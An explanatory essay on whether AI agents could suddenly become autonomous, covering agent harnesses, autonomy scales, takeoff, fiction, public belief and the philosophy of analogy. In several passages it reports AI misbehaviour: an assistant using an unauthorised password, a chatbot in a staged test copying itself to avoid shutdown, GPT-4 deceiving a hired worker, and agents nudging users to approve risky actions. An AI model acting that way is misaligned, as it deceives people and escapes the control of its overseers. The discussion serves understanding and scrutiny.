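# Could AI suddenly become autonomous? How to judge analogies about technological takeoff

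## What would it mean for an AI to become autonomous, and to do so suddenly?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is autonomous to the degree that it chooses and carries out steps without a person deciding each one. A spelling checker that underlines a word and waits has very little autonomy. A program that takes the instruction "find out why the website is slow and fix it", works for six hours and then reports back has a good deal. Engineers call the second kind of program an agent, meaning a system that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its actions based on the results of earlier ones.

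Popular discussion is mostly about a more dramatic possibility. Many people expect, or fear, that a machine will one day suddenly acquire a will of its own, without anyone having built it in. We can call this idea, familiar from generations of fiction, "awakening." A common reply is that no loom, locomotive or autopilot ever did such a thing, so AI will not either. Other people compare AI with the evolution of human intelligence, or with a nuclear chain reaction. These are all arguments by analogy, and to judge them we first need to know what is supposed to happen, because "the AI woke up" combines several claims.

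### Four claims in one phrase

Saying that an AI "became autonomous" can mean that it became conscious, acquired its own goals, suddenly became more capable, or began to act outside what people had authorised. Any of these can happen without the others, as some invented cases show, although films tend to present them together.

Suppose that a program for sorting photographs of leaves became conscious, in the sense that it began to have experiences, but gained no skill or new aims. It would sort the leaves exactly as before, and nobody outside could tell that it had changed.

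Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner is trained in a hundred flats where the charging dock is always under a window. In a house where the dock is in the hall, it still heads for the window. It has an aim that nobody meant to give it, to the limited extent that a vacuum cleaner has aims, but it cleans no better than before and stays in the rooms it is allowed to enter.

A translation program might handle three languages on Monday and sixty on Tuesday, after its developers install a new version. Its abilities have increased suddenly, but it still translates only when someone pastes in a text.

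Suppose an office assistant program, no more capable than it was last month, has to finish a sales report by five o'clock. One table it needs is password-protected. The program finds the password in an old email, opens the table and finishes the report. The user set the goal, but nobody authorised the program to use the password.

The claim that an AI would become conscious matters least to the rest of the subject. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the debate for conflating distinct scenarios and sets out the usual argument for losing control of an AI. In that argument, people find it hard to specify what they want. Whatever a system's final goal, certain instrumental goals will serve it, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. The system may improve itself until it is more capable than people. It then resists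 correction, and it is too capable for anyone to overrule. Consciousness is not part of any step, so a proof that machines cannot be conscious would make none of them stronger or weaker.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, give an account of agency that does not require human-like mental states. On their account, a robot can cross a room and carry out complex tasks there without holding beliefs about the room as a person would. Some might object that only something with a mind can have real goals. The account settles that question by definition, which will not satisfy everyone, but the definition is enough for predicting what the robot does next.

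The phrase "goals of its own" may refer to by-products of training, as with the vacuum cleaner. It may also refer to instrumental goals that follow from an assigned one, as when a system avoids being switched off because it could not otherwise finish its work. Or it may refer to goals the system generates itself, which is the only meaning close to an awakening. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put the ability to generate goals at the top of a scale of goal complexity, and none of the four systems they rated, which included a chatbot and a driverless car, reached that level. Those systems dated from early 2025 or before, so the ratings are weak evidence about newer ones.

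### How developers build and run a present-day system

A current agent has two main parts, a model and a harness. The model is a neural network, which consists of simple processing units and a very large set of numbers, called weights, that set the strength of the connections between them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers produce a model. In pre-training, they feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network gets something wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. The rewards may be based on human preferences or on an automatic check,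 such as whether a mathematical answer is correct.

Developers choose a model's training examples and rewards rather than writing its behaviour as a list of rules. Training reinforces whatever behaviour scores well, so the model can acquire an aim that nobody intended.

By itself, a language model takes in text and returns text. To make it act, developers wrap it in a harness, the software that runs the model in a loop and gives it memory, tools and permissions. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains the harness of Codex, a coding agent from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Simplified, it works like this:

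1. The harness assembles a prompt, which contains the user's request, a list of available tools and a description of what the agent may do.
2. It sends the prompt to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request to use a tool, for example to run a command that lists the files in a folder.
3. If the model has requested a tool, the harness runs the command and appends the result to the prompt.
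4. It sends the longer prompt back to the model, and the cycle repeats, possibly hundreds of times, until the model returns a message for the user.

Codex sends the whole history again with every request, and when the history grows too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter version. A written record thus connects step 40 to step 41. The AI company Anthropic builds the same separation into a hosted service for its model Claude. *Scaling Managed Agents* distinguishes the session (a log of all events), the harness, and the sandbox, a closed-off environment where the model can run code and edit files. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last event. Anyone who believes that such a system woke up should explain which part changed: the weights, the log, the harness or the permissions.

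Permissions can be written instructions to the model or barriers in the software. Bolin describes a message in the prompt that lists the folders the agent may write to and explains when it should ask before running a command. Codex also has a sandbox, which covers the command tool that comes with the harness, but tools from outside have to enforce their own limits. Written instructions restrain a model only as far as it follows them, whereas software barriers work regardless, unless something gets around them. In an early Anthropic design, the code that Claude wrote ran in the same place as the access credentials, so an attacker could expose them just by tricking Claude into reading its own environment. Anthropic's engineers could have issued credentials with narrower powers, but they judged that this would rely on an assumption about what Claude could not do with them, so they moved the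 credentials out of the sandbox's reach.

Such a system can gain autonomy in several ways. People can grant it, by widening the system's permissions or no longer requiring it to ask. Developers can build it in, by training a model to work through long tasks alone. Or the system can take it, by doing something its tools allow but its instructions forbid, as some real agents have done. Only the last of these resembles the popular story, and even that doesn't require the system to develop a new will. The office assistant with the old email, for example, took some autonomy to finish a sales report.

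### Degrees of autonomy

Researchers disagree on what counts as an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with one from Anthropic that stresses the model's control over its own process and use of tools. A yes-or-no test of autonomy is therefore not very useful, and engineers have long preferred scales. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces these scales to a ten-level one that Sheridan and Verplank designed for operating undersea equipment remotely.

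*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels of autonomy, based on the role that remains for the user.

| Level | The user is | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | an operator | The user plans and decides; the agent helps on request |
| 2 | a collaborator | Both plan and work; the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | a consultant | The agent leads, and asks for advice and preferences |
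| 4 | an approver | The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck or needs consent to a consequential act |
| 5 | an observer | The agent does everything; the user can read the log and press an off-switch |

An ordinary chatbot is at level 1 because it answers when someone asks, and the person decides what to do with the answer. A coding agent that works through the night and stops only for a missing password or a risky command is at level 4. The same agent would be at level 5 if it were not required to stop. Developers are working towards that end of the scale. An engineer at Anthropic, for example, describes months of work on getting Claude to build complete applications without human intervention.

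The scale measures how little a person takes part, not how much there is to decide. A thermostat therefore belongs near the top, above the coding agent, even though it has little to decide. Someone sets the dial in October, and the thermostat runs the boiler until spring without further input. It doesn't strictly meet level 5, which leaves the user only an off-switch, because the user can still turn the dial. Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from agency, by which they mean the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. Their example of high autonomy and low agency is an agent that can use only a calculator and runs unsupervised in the background.

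*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) instead defines an agent's autonomy as the most complex task it can complete from beginning to end above a chosen success rate. This reverses the ranking, putting the thermostat at the bottom and the coding agent at the top. Neither measure is wrong, and the systems that worry people score high on both because they make many decisions without human direction.

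Feng and colleagues' main claim is that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separable from its capability. A developer can hold a very capable agent at a low level by making it consult its user before every action. Raising the level is just as easy. In Codex, changing the approval mode mid-conversation amounts to adding one message to the prompt, so an agent can move up a level in a second without any change to its model.

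A design decision about autonomy holds only if the system and its users keep to it. Feng and colleagues themselves ask how an agent with aims contrary to its user's might gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions. Such an agent could be classed as level 4 but operate close to level 5, without the change having happened on any particular date. People cede more control with each step up in autonomy, as *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues, and this holds however the step comes about.

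### Takeoff, discontinuity and "sudden"

Two terms from the debate about AI's future sound like synonyms for "sudden", and are not. Takeoff is the passage from AI roughly as capable as people to AI far more capable. It may take days or decades. A discontinuity is a jump on some measure far above what the past trend predicted. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of historical cases that its compilers last substantially updated in 2020, expresses the size of a jump in years of progress:

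size of the discontinuity = (new value − last value) ÷ past yearly progress − years elapsed

Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining 2 units a year. If it now stands at 800, it has made 100 years of progress at the earlier rate in only 5 years, a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything above that large.

How sudden an advance looks depends heavily on the measure, and also on the curve used to project past progress. AI Impacts finds that nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy released per weight of explosive. They may have been no advance at all in cost-effectiveness, though the evidence for that is weak. The steamship *Great Eastern* was some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, which steepens faster than any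 exponential.

Change can also be very fast without being discontinuous, though that might not reassure people living through it. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* uses "continuous, but fast" to describe growth like that of the world economy over ten thousand years, which fits a single hyperbolic curve even though the industrial revolution looks like an explosion on that timescale. The AI researcher Paul Christiano described takeoff in these terms, as another, faster step in growth already under way.

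A change can be sudden in three senses. It is sudden inside the system if whatever produces the behaviour forms or changes quickly, for example over a few training steps or through one edit to the system's permissions. It is sudden on a chosen measure if the score jumps above its trend. It is sudden to observers if they did not expect it.

A simple calculation shows how the first two can differ. Suppose a task requires fifty consecutive steps, each with the same independent chance of success. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the whole task in about 0.5% of attempts. At 95% per step it completes 8%, and at 99% it completes 61%. On a graph of finished tasks, a gradual rise of nine percentage points in per-step reliability can look like a jump from useless to useful.

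Surprise is a separate matter from suddenness because it depends on what people can observe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders know especially little about systems that AI companies use only internally, so the public can learn of a year's steady progress all at once. A change of approval mode is abrupt within the system, but it may surprise nobody until the agent does something its user would have refused. Even people who are using an agent can misjudge it. Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over.

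In the awakening story, the sudden change happens inside the system. As evidence, people often cite a jump on a graph or their own astonishment, but neither establishes what happened inside. The remaining questions are in which of these senses, if any, autonomy can arrive suddenly, and what comparisons with the past can tell us about it.

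## Where does the idea of a machine waking up come from?

In June 1863, Samuel Butler, an English writer then running a sheep farm in New Zealand, published one of the first arguments that machines might one day rule people. His letter to a Christchurch newspaper, *Darwin Among the Machines*, applies the theory of evolution to engines and clocks. Butler proposed that machines change because people keep the useful ones, much as nature keeps some variants of animals and discards others, and that in the process people give machines more and more "self-regulating, self-acting power". Butler expected this to take ages, and he described no moment when a machine wakes up. In the end, people would be to machines what dogs and horses are to people, well treated but not in charge.

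The letter is half a joke (its example of a vestigial organ is the bump under the bowl of a tobacco pipe), but the mechanism is clear. Butler himself pointed out a gap in it, which is that machines do not breed, so people would have to go on building them.

Butler's preface to *Erewhon* describes how he rewrote and enlarged the letter as he developed the novel, which appeared in 1872. In *The Book of the Machines*, a treatise inside the novel, a philosopher from an imaginary country asks what an observer ignorant of science would have thought of the earth when it was a hot, lifeless ball. The observer would have sworn that nothing conscious could come of it, and would have been wrong. The philosopher concludes that machines having little consciousness now gives "no security" against their becoming conscious later. He adds that if a plant that closes on a fly already has some trace of consciousness,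 the better machines may have one too. If it has none, then conscious people descend from things without consciousness, and conscious machines could do the same.

This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a machine can't wake up because none has yet, but it doesn't show how likely that is or when it might happen. The philosopher fears the speed at which machines are changing, not any existing machine. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, referred to *Erewhon* in 1951 when he suggested that people should expect machines to take control at some stage.

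### The moment of waking

Two stories of the 1960s had machines wake up in a single moment, rather than over ages as Butler had imagined. In Arthur C. Clarke's "Dial F for Frankenstein" (1964), satellites link the world's telephone networks, and one day in 1975 all the phones start ringing. The network has become a mind, with switches in place of neurons. By the time the characters decide to shut down the satellites, the satellites no longer respond. In Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), the authorities on the Moon keep adding hardware to one computer until it has more than one and a half times as many artificial neurons as a human brain has real ones. The narrator says that it "woke up" and declines to argue about whether a machine can really be self-aware.

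In both, enough connected parts produce a mind. Heinlein put the brain at about ten billion neurons and gave his computer a little over fifteen billion parts. Neuroscientists now estimate that the brain has about 86 billion neurons, so by Heinlein's rule his computer had far too few parts to wake up. The main chip in a recent phone can have more than fifteen billion transistors, yet it shows no sign of a mind. A transistor is much simpler than a neuron, so this doesn't prove that size is irrelevant. But the number of parts explains little unless we also know how they are connected and what shaped the connections.

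Heinlein's computer is friendly and helps the Moon's inhabitants rebel. In *False Gods and Libertarians*, Ian Campbell traces its goodwill to the language and community it shares with people.

HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), is a talking member of the crew from the start, so it never wakes up. It becomes erratic, possibly because it has to keep secrets from the astronauts. When they consider switching it off, it concludes that this would endanger the mission, and it kills most of them. HAL's story is therefore closer to the argument about instrumental goals than to an awakening.

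Other films offer much less explanation. Popular Science's article *The End Is A.I* (about 2014) accuses science-fiction writers of "leaving the room during the birth of machine sentience". In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), an American and a Soviet defence computer exchange data that nobody in the film can see and within minutes merge into one all-knowing being. In *The Terminator* (1984), the military system Skynet simply "got smart". The 1991 sequel adds that it became self-aware about 25 days after its operators turned it on.

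The observation fits these films and Clarke. It fits less well with another of the article's examples, *True Names* (1981), a novella by the computer scientist Vernor Vinge. In the novella, the mind grows over many years from a forgotten piece of a security program as the networks around it become more powerful. Readers learn this only in the final scene, but Vinge does explain how the mind developed. Butler describes almost nothing except the process. Film-makers have an obvious reason to skip it, since months of gradual change would be dull to watch.

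The same article argues that real engineers were only building better specialised systems, not moving towards general intelligence. That claim has held up badly, since a single language model can now draft a contract, write code and explain a diagnosis. The gap in the stories was not evidence of what engineers would go on to build.

Vinge also wrote the best-known non-fiction version, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). It lists four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that are "awake", large networks that "wake up" together with their users, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He didn't explain how a network would wake up, except by pointing to steadily improving hardware. He expected the software to take many false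 starts, which sounds like ordinary engineering.

The speed in Vinge's account comes from a later step, in which intelligent machines design better ones. He credits this idea to the mathematician I. J. Good. Vinge expected the trigger to be a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers, and imagined one of them protesting, "We were just tweaking some parameters". This would seem sudden to observers, but the change inside the machine could still have been gradual. Vinge admitted that he had "only analogies to point to" for what would happen a month or two later, and he chose the rise of humankind.

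### What the public believes

In 2023 about one in five American adults believed that some existing AI was sentient, and the median forecast was that sentient AI would arrive in five years. These figures come from *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025), which reports surveys from 2021 and 2023 with a total of 3,500 responses. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 838 American adults and 582 AI researchers how likely it was that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by certain dates. The median answers for 2034 were 30% among the public and 25% among the researchers, rising to 60% and 70% for 2100.

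These questions are about experience, not about a will, and a leaf-sorting program could have the first without the second.

For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked nearly 13,000 Americans for "the best metaphor for how AI works". They recruited participants online between May 2023 and August 2024, about a thousand in each of twelve months. Participants completed the sentence "AI is like ..." and gave a reason. About 90% of the 11,790 usable answers fell into 20 groups, among them tool, thief, brain and god.

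The researchers then scored how human-like each metaphor made AI sound. They replaced "AI" in the sentence with a blank and had a language model estimate which pronoun belonged there:

human-likeness = log (probability of "he" or "she" ÷ probability of "it")

"AI is a teacher" scores above zero for human-likeness because "he is a teacher" is much more common than "it is a teacher". Over the period, average human-likeness rose by 34%, and a similar measure of warmth rose by 41%. People increasingly talked about AI as they talk about a person. This doesn't show that they believed it was one, since someone who compares a chatbot to a teacher may only mean that it explains things well.

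### Why people see a mind in the machine

Anthropomorphism is the habit of attributing human qualities, such as wishes and feelings, to things that are not human. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews several explanations of it. One, from the psychologist Justin Barrett, is based on how much harm different mistakes do. Someone who mistakes a rustling bush for a predator wastes a little effort, but the opposite mistake may be fatal. If the second mistake is a hundred times as harmful as the first, it is better to run whenever the chance of a predator is above about 1%. An animal that follows this rule will see many predators that are not there, but will still do better than a more sceptical one.

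People can see intentions even in simple moving shapes. In a classic experiment, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people an animation of triangles and circles, and the viewers described a chase, a conflict and an escape.

Conversation is a much stronger trigger. Until recently only people could hold a varied conversation, so fluent language was good evidence of a mind, and Descartes considered it the only reliable outward sign of thought. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a simple chatbot called ELIZA, and some users credited it with understanding. Language models produce far better text, and Freire and colleagues call the resulting impression "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds. Knowing that the text comes from a computer may not dispel the impression. Freire and colleagues do not conclude that it is always a mistake to attribute mental states to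 a machine. But the impression of a mind is very weak evidence if people would have it whether or not there was one.

In the best-known case, from 2022, a Google engineer named Blake Lemoine claimed publicly that LaMDA, a language model he had been testing, was sentient. The conversations he released included sentences about a deep fear of being turned off. Google rejected the claim and fired him. But early in those conversations, Lemoine had asked LaMDA to confirm that it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient. A model that produces plausible continuations tends to answer yes to such a question, and its training text contains many stories about machines that wake up and fear being switched off.

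Since 2025, some ordinary users have come to believe that they awakened a chatbot by talking to it. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) collects cases from online forums, many involving GPT-4o, a model OpenAI then offered in ChatGPT. In a typical case, the chatbot takes on a name and a personality, and the user starts posting messages on its behalf.

The way developers train and run these systems explains much of this without any awakening. When a user hints that there is someone inside, the model plays the part, because it was trained partly on human approval. It stays in character because it bases each reply on the conversation so far, and a memory feature can carry the character into the next conversation. Some users in Lopez's cases also share texts that recreate the same character in a fresh conversation, with no change to the model's weights. Users can sincerely believe in the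 character, and it can be quite consistent, even if nobody is there.

### The case against horror stories

Quanta Magazine's April 2026 essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* compares two popular stories with the transcripts behind them. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has often told how GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, hired a worker through the website Taskrabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep out robots, and claimed to have a vision impairment when the worker became suspicious. He leaves out that researchers told the model to hire somebody, gave it an account, a false name and a credit card, and helped when it lost track of the job.

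The other story comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks. He told an audience in London that a chatbot had copied itself to another server because it did not want to be shut down. The transcripts show that researchers had instructed the chatbot to promote renewable energy "at all cost". They had also given it a company email explaining why it would be replaced and how it might copy itself.

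These corrections undermine the idea that a will to live appeared from nowhere. They do less to weaken the argument about instrumental goals, which Hinton relied on when the magazine questioned him. The instructions quoted in Quanta Magazine gave the system the goal of promoting renewable energy, and the copying served that goal. The episode is therefore poor evidence that the system woke up, but it is some evidence, from a heavily staged test, that a system can adopt self-preservation as a means to another goal.

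Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, also rejects Hinton's argument. She says that a person sent to fetch coffee does not first try to accumulate all the resources in the world, and that nobody worries that the video generator Sora is scheming to stay switched on. She argues that people suspect chatbots of this because chatbots use language. The coffee example is a good objection to the extreme version of the argument, in which every goal leads to seeking all available resources. It is weaker against a modest version, in which goals lead to some self-protection, since a person fetching coffee will step out of the way of a car. People also have other aims and scruples that limit what they will do to complete an errand, and whether an AI system has anything similar depends on its training.

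The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo goes further and denies that present systems have real autonomy. He uses the word only for things that must constantly maintain themselves, as a living cell maintains its membrane, and that can fail to do so. A language model's output has no effect on whether the model continues to exist, so nothing is at stake for it. A machine that did have something at stake would be less useful to people, because it might ask to postpone its work. Di Paolo may well be right about what caring requires, but an agent could block its own shutdown without caring about it.

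Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter wrote the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* in July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. They argue that "anthropomorphic seduction" makes such an incident sound like an awakening. In their account, the model was identical before and after the break-in, and its goal came from outside, through the harness. They add that people who say an agent went rogue are blaming the technology and excusing the company's engineering. If they are right that the weights didn't change, the model did not acquire a new will during the test. But those weights could have contained an unwanted tendency since training.

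A danger can be real even if the usual explanation for it is wrong. For centuries people believed that bad air from marshes caused malaria, which is how the disease got its name. The marshes were dangerous, but because mosquitoes bred there. The false theory still did harm, since it directed attention to smells instead of insects. Similarly, people who expect a machine to wake up may look for signs of consciousness and overlook a change in its permissions.

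The essay in Quanta Magazine concludes that there is no reason to fear AI systems tricking or destroying people to avoid a shutdown, unless people tell them to. Debunking two anecdotes isn't enough to support that conclusion, and the exception is a large one because people constantly give agents goals. The experts are more careful. Riemer and Peter think it is worth worrying that these systems sometimes act in ways nobody thought to prevent. Mitchell warned that a system with access to someone's bank account could do catastrophic damage even if it was only playing a role.

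## When does an analogy count as evidence?

People who argue about whether machines could wake up rely mostly on analogies. The philosopher in Butler's novel compared machines with the lifeless earth from which conscious beings eventually came. Vinge, who conceded that he had only analogies to go on, compared the arrival of superhuman machines with the rise of humankind. People who reply that no loom ever woke up are also using an analogy, between AI and earlier machines. Philosophers since Aristotle have tried to work out when an analogy gives us a reason to believe something. They have not agreed on a rule, but they have a fairly good idea of what to consider.

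The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), an entry by the philosopher Paul Bartha, gives an analogical argument this form:

1. We know that S and T are alike in some ways.
2. S also has another feature, Q.
3. So T has Q too, or something close to it.

S is the familiar case, called the source, and T is the unfamiliar case, called the target. The conclusion may be false even if both premises are true, so the most anyone can claim is that it is plausible.

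Galileo argued this way in 1610. Through his telescope he saw points of light on the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight. The points grew and then joined the bright part. On earth, mountain tops catch the morning sun while the plains are still dark, so he concluded, correctly, that the moon has mountains.

### Why resemblance is not enough

The same form of argument has also led good scientists to false conclusions. John Norton, a philosopher of science, collects examples in *The Material Theory of Induction*. The moon has depressions that look like seas on earth, but they contain no water. Heat passes from hotter things to colder ones much as a fluid flows. The total amount of a fluid stays the same as it moves, so many physicists inferred that the total amount of heat does too. By the middle of the nineteenth century, James Joule and others had shown that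 work can turn into heat and heat into work, so the total can change. Sound waves need a medium such as air, and water waves need water. Light is also a wave, so physicists assumed that it needed a medium too, which they called the ether. They gave up the ether after Einstein introduced relativity.

These analogies did not look weak at the time. Logic textbooks warn against "false analogy", but Norton points out that we know these analogies are false only because we have since learned, in other ways, how heat and light work. George Joyce's logic textbook added the condition that the shared feature must have a causal connection with the inferred one. That condition would not have ruled out the ether analogy, since the motion of a sound wave does depend on a medium.

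Any reasoning that goes beyond the evidence will sometimes fail, so a few false conclusions don't discredit reasoning by analogy. A more serious problem is that its bare form also admits arguments with no force at all. The philosopher Peter Achinstein compared swans with line segments. The relations "same colour as" and "same length as" behave alike logically, since in both cases, if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to infer that segments of the same length do too.

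John Stuart Mill thought that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant makes the conclusion a little more probable. A long list of resemblances does occasionally help, but the number of items means little, because it depends on how finely someone divides the list. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve things that lightning had in common with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its crooked path and its sulphurous smell. He counted "giving light" and "colour of the light" separately, though he could have merged them. Metal points attracted the laboratory fluid. Franklin did not know whether they attracted lightning, but he thought it probable and proposed an experiment.

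### The two-column table

In a 1921 book on probability, the economist John Maynard Keynes called the known similarities between two things the positive analogy and the known differences the negative analogy. The neutral analogy covers whatever we know about the source but not yet about the target. The feature someone wants to infer always starts in the neutral analogy.

In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse arranged these parts in a table, with the source in one column and the target in the other. Horizontal relations are the similarities and differences between the columns. Vertical relations are the links within a column, especially the causal link between the shared features and the inferred one. Most people who defend or attack an analogy talk about the horizontal relations, but whether the analogy is any good usually depends on the vertical ones.

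In 1785, Thomas Reid noted that the other planets resemble the earth in several ways and concluded that it was not unreasonable to think they might have inhabitants. The table below applies his argument to Mars to show how the method works. The third column shows where each row belongs in Keynes's scheme, and the last column covers the vertical relation.

| Earth (source) | Mars (target) | Part of the analogy | Does it help to explain life on earth? |
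| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| orbits the sun, which lights it | the same | positive | yes, most living things depend on sunlight |
| turns on its axis | the same | positive | a little, since no side stays dark for long |
| has a moon | has two | positive | doubtful |
| has gravity | the same | positive | partly, since gravity holds air and water |
| has lasting liquid water on its surface | not established in 1785; none today | neutral, later negative | yes, all known life needs water |
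| has a thick atmosphere | not established in 1785; very thin today | neutral, later negative | yes, it keeps water liquid and the surface warm |
| supports life | ? | the feature to infer | |

(The row about moons flatters Reid. Astronomers discovered the moons of Mars only in 1877, and he had other planets in mind.)

Leaving out the moons, the rows as they stood in 1785 show three similarities and no established difference. The last column is much less encouraging. The earth's moon gets sunlight, turns on its axis and has gravity, but nothing lives there. The facts Reid knew about Mars do little to explain life on earth, and he lacked the ones that matter most for explaining it.

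The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Mill appears to have rejected Reid's argument because people knew so little about the planets, whereas the logician Susan Stebbing found it suggestive because Reid claimed so little. Mill was applying the standard textbook rule that ignorance of the two cases weakens an analogy, and Stebbing the rule that a modest conclusion is easier to support than a bold one. I think both were right, because Reid gave people a reason to look for life on other planets but hardly any reason to expect it.

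A difference between two cases can support an analogy's conclusion. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, and the planetary scientist Chris McKay has argued by analogy that simple life might exist, or have existed, on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and so less like Antarctica than it is today. Since cold makes it harder for life to survive, that difference makes early Mars a better candidate for life than Mars today.

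A strong analogy can also rest on very few similarities. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds with structures similar to morphine's as treatments for spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. Schaumann conjectured that it might also relieve pain, and tests on animals and eventually on people confirmed this. His analogy rested on two similarities, fewer than Reid's, but each was closely connected to the conclusion. A drug's structure largely determines what it does in the body, and the curled tail was a sign that meperidine was acting on the nervous system as morphine does.

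Hesse turned this idea into a set of requirements. The source and the target must resemble each other in observable ways, the relations among the source's properties must be causal, and the known differences between source and target must not involve any of the source's essential properties or causes. Each requirement is slightly too strict. Mathematicians reason by analogy about things that nobody can observe. Franklin knew of no causal link between a smell of sulphur and an attraction to metal points. Which properties are essential depends on the conclusion being drawn. Hesse held that the comparison between heat and a fluid became unacceptable once physicists knew that heat is not conserved. The comparison can no longer show that heat is a substance, but engineers can still rely on the fact that heat flow and fluid flow obey equations of the same form.

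### Starting from the link

Bartha's own theory, the articulation model (2010), begins with the vertical relation. Someone who offers an analogy must first state a prior association, a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the inferred one. This connection may be a cause, an explanation, a mathematical proof or a strong correlation, so the model allows Franklin's argument. Stating the connection shows which features of the source are critical to it. The argument must also have potential for generalisation, meaning that there is no compelling reason to think the same connection fails in the target.

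In geometry, for example, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter. By analogy, does the cube have the largest volume of all boxes whose edges have a given total length?

For a rectangle with sides x and y, fixing the perimeter fixes the sum x + y. Call that sum c. Then:

area = x(c − x)

The area is largest where its rate of change, c − 2x, equals zero. That happens when x = c/2, which makes y = c/2 as well, so the rectangle is a square. The proof uses a formula for the area, a fixed sum and a method for finding a maximum. Boxes have counterparts of all three, so the conjecture is worth pursuing. The volume is the product of three sides, a fixed total edge length fixes x + y + z, and the method also works with more than one variable. In this case the conjecture is easy to prove. The volume, xy(c − x − y), is largest when x, y and z all equal c/3, which makes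 the box a cube. The proof does not depend on any of the many differences between rectangles and boxes.

*Norton's material theory of analogy* (Bartha, 2020) describes a test for arguments by analogy. An argument passes if we know that the target has at least one critical feature and don't know that it lacks any. Its conclusion is then a serious possibility, worth investigating. The articulation model then grades the arguments that pass by how strong the prior association is, how far the similarities extend, and whether other analogies support the same conclusion.

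Bartha also explains why passing the checks should matter. Suppose you knew no more about the source than you now know about the target. Dismissing Q would have been a mistake, because the source turned out to have Q. Your knowledge of the target today is the same in every critical respect, so you should not dismiss Q for the target either.

This seems right to me, but it doesn't establish how likely an outcome is. Suppose last week's lottery winner bought a ticket, and so did you. Winning depends on having a ticket and on the numbers drawn. You have the ticket, and nobody knows the numbers yet, so the argument passes both checks, but it shows only that you might win. To find out how likely that is, you would need to consider everyone who bought a ticket, not just the winner. The same difficulty arises whenever people choose a source because it has the feature that interests them. Forecasters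 try to address it with reference classes, the sets of past cases to which a new one belongs.

### Norton's objection, and Bartha's answer

Norton calls the articulation model the best-developed account of analogy he has found in philosophy, but he thinks it goes in the wrong direction. When a bad argument fits a formal scheme, the scheme's defenders add a condition containing a word such as "causal" or "critical", which someone has to interpret case by case. In deductive logic, by contrast, "If A then B; A; therefore B" is valid whatever A and B are. Norton concludes that no scheme for analogies works regardless of content, however many conditions people add.

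In Norton's view there is also no general principle that things alike in some respects are alike in others. What justifies an inference is a particular fact that holds of both the source and the target. He calls it the "fact of analogy". In Galileo's case, the fact is that straight rays of sunlight cast shadows on the moon just as they do on earth. Given that, the mountains follow, and so does their height:

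height = √(R² + d²) − R

Here R is the radius of the moon and d is the distance from the edge of the sunlight to a peak that has just lit up. Galileo saw peaks light up at a twentieth of the moon's diameter from the edge, which gives a height of about half a percent of the radius. He estimated that the highest mountain was four miles high.

The earth is just a convenient example in this argument. Norton notes that Galileo could equally have described a person turning towards a lantern, whose nose lights up before the rest of the face. Galileo still took a risk in accepting that the moving patches were shadows, since something other than mountains might have produced the same pattern. He suspected that dense vapour surrounded the moon, and he had to assume that it did not bend the light enough to mislead him.

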